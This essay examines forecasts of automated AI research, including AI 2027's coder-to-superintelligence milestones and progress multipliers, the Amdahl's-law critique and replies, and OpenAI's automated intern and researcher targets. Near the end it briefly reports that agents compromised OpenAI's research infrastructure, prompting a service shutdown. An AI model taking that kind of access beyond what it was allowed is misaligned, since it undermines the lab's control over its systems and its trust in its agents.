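# Automating AI research: single-role milestones and the whole lab in takeoff scenarios

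## What are role milestones, and why do takeoff scenarios use them?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable. It includes ideas, code, data, experiments, training runs and evaluation, along with the infrastructure that supports them. A handful of companies, known as labs, do most of this work at the frontier, and they increasingly use AI to do it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as an integral and growing part of the research pipeline at the leading companies. This has renewed an old speculation that an AI good at AI research could help build a better AI, which would in turn be better at AI research.

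Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it, and the dispute is over how long this takes. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, uses the term a little more narrowly. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, he uses "takeoff speeds" to mean the time between the full automation of coding and AI that outperforms people generally, so he measures takeoff from the automation of a single job.

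A very fast takeoff would be an "intelligence explosion", which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It could come through hardware (more and better chips) or through software, which here covers algorithms, data, code and the way a lab organises its research. Software improvements feed back into research faster, because a lab can put an improved model to work on its own research almost at once, whereas a better chip design has to wait for factories and data centres. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI improves the software that makes better AI, so progress can speed up without additional hardware.

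*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a stricter, economic definition of an explosion. With the stock of computing hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed, the growth rate of AI technology must rise as the technology improves. Each 1% improvement must raise the growth rate by a percentage that does not shrink toward zero, so fast growth at a steady rate does not qualify. Tadepalli fitted the model to recent data and found that an explosion occurred in 49% of simulated cases.

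Chan and colleagues name several things that could prevent it: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time, such as training runs of three months or more. The last two matter for what follows because they concern the parts of a lab's work that AI might not speed up.

### The ladder in AI 2027

The best-known fast-takeoff scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, as its AI progresses from helping with coding to surpassing people at everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, calls it the most detailed public statement of the view that larger models and AI-assisted research could bring general AI within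 a few years.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the story, divides the takeoff into four milestones. The first three are role milestones, which are thresholds of AI ability measured against the job of one kind of worker.

| Milestone | In short | Date in the scenario | Forecast median (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the best coder's job in AI research, faster and in many copies | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 |
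| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the best AI researcher's job, faster and in many copies | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Is vastly better than the best researcher at AI research | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

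By the full definition, a company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its computing budget would be enough to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. Each agent must also finish the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times faster than the company's top coder. A lab with 1,000 researchers would need to be able to run 30,000 agents, each taking an average of one hour to do a job that would take the top coder 30 hours. The agents must also have varied enough expertise to match top coders in other specialities. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a lab to spend on running AI for its own research by then.

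Speed here means how quickly an agent finishes a task, regardless of how fast the model "thinks" or writes. It excludes the time the agent spends waiting for experiments to run. A lab could therefore have a superhuman coder that fully meets the definition while its experiments take as long as before.

More importantly, the definition leaves out part of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland split the research into two activities: selecting experiments (having ideas, ranking them, interpreting results) and implementing them (writing the code, running it, monitoring it). The coder has to be superhuman only at implementation. It doesn't need to have ideas worth testing or know which ideas deserve the lab's scarce computing power. After this milestone, they expect elite human scientists to manage large teams of agents that carry out the scientists' plans. The first superhuman coder will probably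 have some skill at selecting experiments, which people in the field call research taste. In *Timelines Forecast*, a companion supplement, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) guess that it will have at least as much as the median researcher at a frontier lab, though the definition doesn't require this.

The superhuman AI researcher milestone uses the same numbers, 30 times the speed and 30 times as many agents, but applies them to the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including generating ideas and setting priorities. AI could then automate all the research labour in the lab that falls within a researcher's job description.

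Milestones above this point on the ladder are defined by quality. A superintelligent AI researcher must exceed a lab's best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, measured on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios. If the best researcher's labour is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's must be worth nine times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence, the only milestone not tied to a particular job, applies much the same standard to every cognitive task, but the comparison is with a whole profession instead of one company's staff.

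The takeoff forecast assumes that the coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and its later medians all depend on that date. They also assume no increase in the computing power for training. Lifland and Jurkovic's own median forecasts for the coder's arrival were later, at 2030 and 2028 respectively, and a group of three professional forecasters gave a median of 2033. Lifland and Jurkovic defended 2027 as one of the most likely single years, which is a weaker claim than the scenario's title suggests. The intervals in the table also widen quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the whole progression from coder to superintelligence was about a year, but their 80% interval for its end runs past 2100.

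### The progress multiplier

The argument for a fast takeoff depends on the last column of the table, the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the leading AI project. One freely uses AI to speed up its research. The other may not, although it may still experiment on AI models and use them for fixed purposes such as generating training data. Neither may add much computing power. The multiplier is the number of weeks the second project would need to match one week of the first project's work.

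With a superhuman AI researcher, one week produces the progress that would otherwise take about half a year. At the next milestone, a week produces nearly five years of progress, and with artificial superintelligence, about 38 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland based these figures on small surveys and a good deal of guesswork, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast rests substantially on intuitive judgement.

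If a lab runs 30 times as many coding agents as it has human researchers, and each agent works 30 times as fast as a top human coder, the agents supply as much coding labour as 900 top coders per researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would make software progress only five times faster, because the agents do little to speed up other parts of research, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. They therefore don't assume that a lab speeds up in proportion to its fastest worker.

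### Why forecasters describe progress by jobs

"General intelligence" is hard to recognise, so a specific job gives forecasters a clearer target. Most importantly, they can try to connect it to measurements. Lifland and Jurkovic did this in two ways. The first used the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a given success rate. They extended its upward trend to the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. The second method began with RE-Bench, a set of realistic engineering tasks from AI research. They estimated when AI would reach the ceiling of that test, then added time for AI to close the remaining gap between a top score and the real job. In the real job, for instance, codebases are far larger, instructions are vague, several projects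 interact, and nobody supplies a ready-made test of success.

The weak point is deciding what measured performance would amount to doing the job. Asked what time horizon a superhuman coder would need on an extended version of METR's tasks, Lifland gave a median of ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks. Their medians differed by a factor of about 80, even though they agreed on the definition of the role and on the data. More than a year later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to the automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They turned to other measures, mainly how much faster engineers at the labs work with AI.

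Role milestones also match the jobs labs hire for, such as engineer and research scientist. Lab employees have a fair sense of how their best colleagues compare with typical ones, so they can roughly answer a question such as "what if everyone here were as good as the best?" Kokotajlo and Lifland put that question to researchers and engineers they knew at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The same people would find it much harder to answer a question about an AI with twice the general intelligence of today's.

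Role milestones can also be put in a likely order. Coding looks easier to automate than choosing experiments, since examples of code are plentiful and a computer can often check whether a program works. Coding is also part of research, so by definition the superhuman coder cannot arrive after the superhuman researcher. The two could arrive at the same time, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this a 15% chance. Ordering the milestones lets a forecaster estimate each gap separately and account for how AI at one milestone could speed up progress to the next. Lifland told AXRP that the group starts from coding because it wants to know when AI research will become automated, after which progress could become very quick.

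A sequence of milestones this specific is also easy to prove wrong, which is a strength. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities the scenario had predicted for 2025 were advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

The ladder is a forecast from 2025, and its makers have since revised it. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, a milestone that doesn't require 30-fold speed and numbers. It forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier model had. The superhuman AI researcher milestone also has new wording, and by November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues again thought 2027 was the likely date for reaching it (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

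### Tasks, roles and institutions

Roles are one unit for measuring the automation of AI research. Tasks, such as fixing a bug or cleaning a dataset, are a smaller one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has listed more than sixty tasks in the work of a frontier lab and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Tadepalli's model also represents research as a range of tasks rather than job titles, with AI able to perform a growing share of them. Because the tasks complement one another, doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another, and the tasks left to humans can hold back the rest. Even so, an explosion can occur in this model without AI taking over every task, provided the human share shrinks fast enough.

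A role consists of many tasks plus the judgement of which to do and when, so an AI that succeeds at the tasks may still fail at the role. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs, but Epoch AI pointed out that the economic effects of AI remained muted. Apparently, either the benchmark missed some part of those jobs or something around the jobs kept the model's ability from having much economic effect.

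The largest unit is the institution, here the whole lab. A lab contains many roles, but it also has to divide its computing power among competing projects, decide which results to trust, and commit months of work to a single training run. People disagree about whether these are just more tasks that a good enough AI researcher would take on along with the others.

AI 2027 uses two of these units. Its first three milestones describe workers, while its progress multiplier describes a whole project, since the question about N weeks compares everything the project achieves with AI and without it. Each row of the table therefore relies on an inference from a role to an institution, and the forecast of a one-year takeoff depends on that inference holding at every milestone. This raises the questions of whether automating every role in turn amounts to automating the lab, and whether the speedup follows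 the same path.

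## How does AI 2027 turn an automated role into a faster lab?

Most of the takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on two progress multipliers, 5 for the coder and 25 for the researcher, because the later multipliers build on them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the coder's multiplier by listing the ways cheap, fast coding would help a lab and multiplying the gains together. They tried the same method for the researcher, but found the result too high to believe and turned to surveys.

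### Coding 100 times faster, a lab 5 times faster

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder, with its 30-fold speed and numbers, would speed up coding about 100 times. But coding is only part of a lab's work. In the typical month they describe, a big training run takes most of the computing power and several teams share the rest. Each team runs one small experiment a week and debugs its code on miniature runs in between. While one team writes code or studies results, the chips run another team's experiment. With faster coding, the experiments and the discussion around them soon take up nearly all the time.

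The factor of 5 therefore has to come from indirect gains, mostly from getting more out of each hour of computing. The table shows the range AI 2027 gives for each gain, along with the further gains it lists for the researcher.

| Source of speedup | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher (further gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving compute to the most valuable project | 1.5–3 | 1.5–3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2–2 | 1.5–3 |
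| Less waste from bugs and overlong runs | 1.2–2 | 1.5–3 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1–1.5 | 1.1–1.5 |
| Lack of diversity among copies | 0.8–1 | 0.3–1 |
| Better research taste through more thought | – | 2–8 |
| Better research taste through better researchers | – | 1.5–5 |
| Combined (90% interval) | 5.8 (3.4–10) | 417 (130–1,900), including the coder's 5 |

The coder's largest gain comes from letting the lab move compute between projects. Suppose a lab gives its most valuable team 20% of the compute for experiments. Today, giving that team all of it would make the team perhaps 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle or run something unimportant while people wrote code. Once coding takes almost no time, the team can start each experiment soon after the last one ends, and five times the compute makes it about five times faster. The lab can then move its compute to whichever project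 matters most at the moment.

Even a very fast automated coder can't produce this gain alone. Somebody has to rank the projects, take chips away from every other team, and do both again when the ranking changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore assume the lab has already reorganised around the coder. Without this factor, the other four multiply to a little under 3.

People who have worked in such labs disagree about how much better allocation of chips and staff would help. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies how much a company with abundant AI labour would gain from it. Two put the gain at 5% and 20%, and a third thought it didn't matter very much. A fourth thought it would help about as much as eliminating all bugs, which they had put at 1.5 to 2 times. The fifth guessed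 10 to 100 times. A range of 1.5 to 3 times is in the middle of these answers, but three of the five are below it.

Agents could also look for ways to run each experiment at a smaller scale, and the lab could shift effort towards work that needs little compute, such as complicated scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). Agents could check every experiment for bugs before it starts and monitor it as it runs. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. With more code available, the lab could also test more variables in each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply a small penalty to these gains because copies of one model may share blind spots that a diverse group of engineers would not.

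The middles of the five ranges multiply to 5.8, the low ends to about 1.9, and the high ends to 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5 after considering what they had left out. A coder would help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build richer training environments, but there might also be bottlenecks they hadn't thought of. They describe the result as just a guess and warn that their real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

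### Three estimates for the superhuman researcher

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first added seven factors to the list and multiplied them by the coder's 5, which gave 417. They say they set this figure aside simply because it feels too high.

The table suggests that it came out so high because some savings were overcounted. A team that goes from a fifth of the compute to all of it can speed up at most fivefold, yet the two entries for moving compute multiply to as much as 9. Several other factors count the same compute savings twice. For example, if a small experiment settles a question, the lab never runs the large one, so it can't also save time by stopping the large one early.

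Their second method starts from a simpler thought experiment, in which digital copies that work 30 times faster replace all the lab's researchers and engineers. The lab has no more chips than before, so the copies have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work as they experience it. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, and their median answer was 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, reasoning that frontier research needs more compute than the work of the people polled. A larger Twitter poll, with 185 answers, had covered only the effect of having ten times more compute, and its results suggested a gain of somewhat under 2 times.

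AI 2027 calculates that if a tenfold cut leaves 40% of the speed, a 30-fold cut leaves 22%. (Its formula gives 26%, which makes little difference here.) Thirty times the speed at 22% effectiveness is about 7. Lowering the poll's 60% to 40% has a larger effect, since this first step would have come to about 14 with 60%. Lifland wanted to raise the 7 to about 10 because AIs don't sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to leave it.

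Three corrections then turn the fast copies into superhuman researchers:

- There are 30 times as many of them. Extra workers can watch experiments, design them more carefully and pursue theory that needs few chips, but they still compete for the same compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a gain of 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.
- All of them are as good as the best human. In the forecasters' survey of friends from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median of eight answers was that a company of its best people would be 6.25 times faster than one of its median people. A real lab already has some excellent people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland credited the AIs with half the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root, 2.5.
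- They are too alike. For this Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" a penalty between roughly a quarter and 0.95, which works out at about a half.

So 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 gives 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

The third method uses researchers' estimates for a whole company. In interviews held in March 2024 and published by Forethought, the five researchers imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, with every copy thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra compute of their own. Over the shortest period that each researcher considered, their answers imply that AI capabilities would improve at about 1.5, 3, 3.3, 10 and 20 times today's rate. The geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by ratios, is 5.

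Some of the estimates depended heavily on the period. One researcher expected three years of progress to take 0.3 years, a tenfold speedup, but ten years of progress to take three or four, only about a threefold speedup. Another's estimate rose for the longer period, from threefold to between fivefold and tenfold. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One also thought AI workers could bring large gains by coordinating better, since parts of a company may do work of doubtful value and executives can become bottlenecks for information. The answers also included a warning that more engineers can slow a project down, because they have to review one another's code.

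Kokotajlo and Lifland converted the 5 into a multiplier for the superhuman researcher in two steps. First, they doubled it, because the interviewees had estimated overall progress and the multiplier covers only software. They estimated that about half of current progress comes from software and half from more training compute, so a large speedup in software alone is worth about half as much overall. Then they multiplied by the same 2.5 as before, because the interviewees had imagined copies of everyone, not just of the best. The result is 25, or 24 before rounding, with a 90% interval from 5 to 112.

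The rule about software also works in reverse, converting a software multiplier S into an overall speedup. If the compute half of progress continues at its old pace, the overall speedup is (S + 1) / 2. A superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 then gives an overall speedup of 3, and a superhuman researcher's 25 gives 13. Treating the multipliers as the rate at which a lab's models would improve therefore overstates the coder's speedup by two-thirds and nearly doubles the researcher's.

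Kokotajlo and Lifland were encouraged that their second and third methods gave nearly identical results, 26 and 24. But both methods use the same factor of 2.5, and only the second includes a penalty for copies that are too alike. With the same penalty, the third would give about 12. Before the factor and the penalty are applied, the second method gives a software speedup of 21 from 30 fast copies of everyone, and the third gives 10. A factor of two is still good agreement for guesses of this kind, but the methods don't agree as closely as their final results suggest.

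### What the 417 suggests about the 5

Multiplication caused the same problem for the interviewees, who also gave separate estimates of the gains from bug-free experiments, better design, smaller scale and better allocation of resources. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that these gains typically multiply to about 14, whereas the same people gave 5 when they considered the overall pace directly. One researcher's four figures multiply to at least 400, but that person expected overall progress to go 20 times faster. Another's multiply to about 1.5, compared with a direct answer of 3. Slight optimism or pessimism about each of the four factors compounds into a much larger error in their product.

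Overlap and compounding are enough to explain why the gains listed for one role can't simply be multiplied into a gain for the lab. Each gain may be real and still draw on the same chips or decisions as the next. This casts doubt on the coder's multiplier of 5, which comes from the same method that Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected for the researcher. They list the problem as a reason to go below 5.8. A discount as large as the interviews imply, from 14 to 5, would reduce the coder's multiplier to about 2. The right discount may well be smaller, because the coder's list is shorter and its ranges are narrower, but they had no survey to check it against.

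Direct answers aren't measurements either, because nobody in the surveys had worked in a lab with a workforce like this. Forethought found its five interviewees through existing professional contacts and considers their views most typical of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. It also cautions that such a company might not be fully automated, since people may still have to maintain physical infrastructure or meet stakeholders.

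### From multipliers to dates

To turn a multiplier into a date, Kokotajlo and Lifland also have to guess how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone with no help from AI and no extra training compute. For the step from coder to researcher, their median guess is 4 years if the two milestones don't arrive together. They then assume the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during that step, which shortens it to a median of under 4 months.

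In the later steps, human researchers would need a median of 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, and another 95 to reach artificial superintelligence. To estimate the superintelligent researcher's multiplier of 250, Kokotajlo and Lifland reused their survey of friends, whose median estimate was that the best researchers' taste alone makes research 3.25 times faster than the median researcher's. Two such jumps give about 10, which they multiplied by the superhuman researcher's 25. They guessed a further factor of 8 for superintelligence. At these speeds, a century of human work takes about half a year, an estimate that depends largely on how a few employees rated their colleagues.

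Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was the human-only time, because it is hard even to know how to ask about it. The simulation also treats the multipliers as fixed numbers, so the intervals for the dates don't account for the wide intervals around the multipliers. Halving every multiplier would double the time each step takes.

### Newman's critique

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, made the best-known objection to these speedups in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025). Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how fast the whole can go. If AI can't accelerate a task that takes 10% of the time, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster.

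Kokotajlo and Lifland asked readers to imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if carrying them out took half of researchers' time, progress could more than double, because the lab would learn more from each experiment. Time spent is a poor guide to importance here. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described planning as vital but said it took relatively little of a project's time, less than coding and debugging.

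Newman thought the example was too simple because it treats progress as the product of two things. A lab also collects and cleans data, designs evaluations, manages training runs and tests for safety, and a gain in one of these doesn't always make up for a delay in another. In the discussion that followed, he imagined 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI offers little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow, and progress can't be more than 100 times faster. He called a projected speedup of 2,000 times "pricing to perfection".

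Kokotajlo replied that the analysis stood firm and already took such bottlenecks into account. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said in more detail that a superhuman AI researcher must, by definition, at least match the best human researchers at whatever would otherwise hold up the work. So even where its skill is no more than human, it can still do the task 30 times faster. He compared this to pure mathematics, where a vast number of fast copies of the best 1,000 mathematicians could do anything that mathematicians do, however varied the tasks. He argued that the limit in AI research would have to come from compute. But he thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance he expected a slower takeoff.

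Lifland conceded that Newman's objection was more sophisticated than the one he had set out to answer. He said the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers now do to improve AI's research abilities, but he preferred to treat data collection separately. He also cited a larger, unpublished survey of frontier researchers, with results similar to the earlier ones.

In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once a lab had reached each milestone. He had read "AI researcher" as a job title, and now accepted that it meant something much broader. But he thought the broader meaning might make the milestones harder to reach, and he still found the large multipliers hard to believe. He wanted someone to write down everything that goes into making a new model.

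Greenblatt's reply works, but it makes the milestone much less like a single job. By his account, a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision. A broader definition makes it safer to draw conclusions about the whole lab from the automation of the role, but forecasters can then learn less about when the milestone will arrive from tests of coding or research engineering.

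The reply is also weaker for the superhuman coder, which covers only engineering. Greenblatt granted that varied tasks could slow a lab at that stage, though he doubted it would matter much. In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Newman argued that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and that progress depends on compute and data as well as talent. Automating 80% of an engineer's work would therefore fall far short of making a lab five times faster, unless AI brought some other advantage. Kokotajlo and Lifland try to identify such advantages with their factors. The dispute over the fivefold figure is therefore about whether a lab with unlimited coding could get several times more out of its chips, which Amdahl's law can't settle.

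Newman's essay also mentions a delay that researchers inside the lab can't control, because some problems appear only when a product is used at scale. For example, Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, rented a parking lot beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, and its idle cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night. AI 2027's multipliers leave almost no time to discover such problems.

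### Comparing whole companies

Greenblatt later defended a large speedup without listing tasks or factors. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which he wrote with Lifland, compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 employees, none better than today's median, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 workers, all world-class, and the equivalent of 50 years.

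Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. He argues that if cutting labour hurts that much, adding labour should help by a similar amount, so AutomatedCorp should be at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times, which is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 25. The two estimates aren't independent, though, because Greenblatt took the size and speed of the workforce from *AI 2027*.

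The argument assumes that gaining staff would help a lab about as much as losing them would hurt it, and Greenblatt lists several ways this could fail. The most serious is that today's labs may already have roughly the staff that suits their compute, so losing people would hurt more than gaining them would help. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times more water hardly helps without more land. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the field has kept advancing while its compute grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that what matters is the number of experiments a lab can run near the frontier, which hasn't grown in the same way. If that is right, the history of compute is weak evidence about a lab with 50 times the staff and no more room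 for large experiments.

*AI 2027* gives a multiplier for the present as well as for the future, so part of its curve could be checked. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since lowered their estimate for early 2025. The AI Futures Project explained that the first figure predated a METR study in which AI slowed developers down. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February 2026, the speedup of software research scored 17% of the predicted pace. This score compares their newer, lower estimate with the original starting point, as they explained in an exchange on Second Thoughts after Newman took it to mean that the speedup itself was 17% of the prediction. Kokotajlo held that the slope was about what they had expected. Even so, they had overestimated how much AI was helping labs at the time they were writing, when they could ask the people who worked there.

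## What does the "drop-in remote worker" picture assume about the workplace?

The milestones in *AI 2027* specify how good an AI has to be at a job, but not who gives it tasks, which systems it may access, or how it learns the way a particular lab does things. The drop-in remote worker, another milestone named after a kind of employee, does specify how the AI would fit into the workplace. It is an AI agent that an existing organisation can hire much as it would hire a person who works remotely, without redesigning the work.

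Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay on the path to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's agent goes through onboarding, messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software, submits code for review, and can work alone for weeks to finish a large project. The chatbots of 2024 were more like a person in a sealed box whom you could only text. To become such an agent, AI would have to learn to use a computer as people do and to keep working on a problem for much longer. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought, while a big project takes months.

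Aschenbrenner argues that weaker models take work to adopt. If a model can do half of someone's job, the firm has to split the job up, build tools around the model and find a way to check its output. He calls this work "schlep" and thinks it could easily take longer than the remaining improvements to the models. In that case, an agent that needs none of it would arrive while most firms were still struggling to integrate the previous generation. Firms would simply drop the new agent in, and the economic value of AI would jump, an effect he compares to a sonic boom.

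Aschenbrenner treats AI research as especially easy to automate. Researchers at leading labs can do their jobs entirely on a computer, and the job is "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things": read the literature, think of questions, run experiments, interpret the results and repeat. A lab could onboard one automated researcher and then copy it, up to perhaps 100 million human equivalents, with no office politics or time spent getting used to the culture. Aschenbrenner expects the last part of the job to be harder to automate, and sketches a slower path on which AI automates over 90% of research in 2027 or 2028. This makes progress at least three times faster, and ten times faster a year later. In describing this path, he mentions the workplace only briefly, as some "hiccups" in coordinating a giant organisation of automated researchers.

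### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI has also framed its targets as job titles. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In a post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he added that the company might "totally fail", and he defined neither title. When someone asked during a livestream that week when artificial general intelligence would arrive, Altman replied that the term had become overloaded and that OpenAI would aim for the automated researcher and define what that meant, as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* recounts.

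In its September 6 report *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI declared that it had met the intern goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition covers an intern's assignments but omits most of an internship. Human interns also learn whom to ask and what the group cares about, and the good ones return as researchers.

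A second OpenAI report, in November, gives some idea of how much direction the agents needed. In October, agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise. A system that finishes only about a third of these longer tasks unaided can still count as an intern, because the definition allows for direction and sets no success rate.

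OpenAI's target for 2028 is more demanding. It wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). According to Fortune (2026), this researcher would also set its own research questions.

Neither target requires a drop-in worker in Aschenbrenner's sense, a new colleague who fills an existing job. OpenAI's agents don't work that way either, because one researcher often directs several of them. More than two-thirds of its researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

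### Replacing the engineer who keeps training runs healthy

The drop-in picture depends on four assumptions about the workplace:

- Jobs have clean boundaries.
- The context a worker needs is written down, or a newcomer can pick it up on the job.
- Colleagues go on working as before when one role changes hands.
- Everything that matters passes through a remote worker's screen.

An engineer's job might be to keep training runs working. A frontier run can occupy thousands of chips for months. Chips fail, a data file turns out to be corrupt, or the loss (a measure of error that should fall steadily) suddenly jumps. The engineer notices the problem, finds the cause, restarts the run from a saved copy, and sometimes argues for stopping it.

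Watching a training run looks like the easiest part of the job to hand over. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported from OpenAI's figures that agents succeed at 79% of such checks but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a trained model. A fault in that software can stall reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks and so has to be run during training. An agent with this mix of abilities would watch the run overnight and leave the hard repairs to someone else. That would split the job and create a handover for someone to manage. The decision to stop a run was never fully part of the job, since other people at OpenAI also have a say in whether to scale or pause a system.

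OpenAI's experience supports the assumption about context more than one might expect. Its staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments noticed attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main channel for technical help also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Agents could evidently handle much of what engineers used to explain in person.

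Other knowledge is harder to acquire, as two of Aschenbrenner's own observations suggest. An intern at a frontier lab kept proposing experiments that a senior researcher said were unnecessary because the results were already predictable. Aschenbrenner also says that thousands of academics contribute so little to frontier progress partly because they lack the detailed knowledge of training that the labs have built up. An agent inside the lab could learn much of this, and Aschenbrenner expects copies to learn from one another's experience. But training runs that last for months are infrequent, and if a certain failure appears only at the largest scale, a thousand copies of the engineer have no more chances to see it than one person has.

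The assumption that colleagues carry on as before is the least accurate. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, partly because the company had more computing power, and more experiments mean more runs to look after. The engineers from the discontinued office hours moved on to improving other systems. Researchers took up supervising agents, which had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months. These changes may well be good for the lab, but they mean that the engineer's job as it stood in January has changed by the time an agent can do it.

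Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects this to happen nearly everywhere. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he describes jobs as bundles of tasks and companies as even larger bundles. As AI takes over some tasks, people quickly redefine the job around those it can't yet do.

The last assumption is that an agent can do the whole job over a remote connection. A human engineer working from home also depends on a technician to replace a failed chip, so an agent's inability to do physical work is a smaller handicap than it seems. Getting permission to act is the harder problem. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

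On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It brought the service back with many more restrictions. In August, it confined its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Companies don't normally rebuild their systems when they hire another engineer. Keeping training runs healthy requires deep access to the machines, and a lab may be especially reluctant to give that access to the agents that could do the job best.

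### Tests that come close to whole jobs

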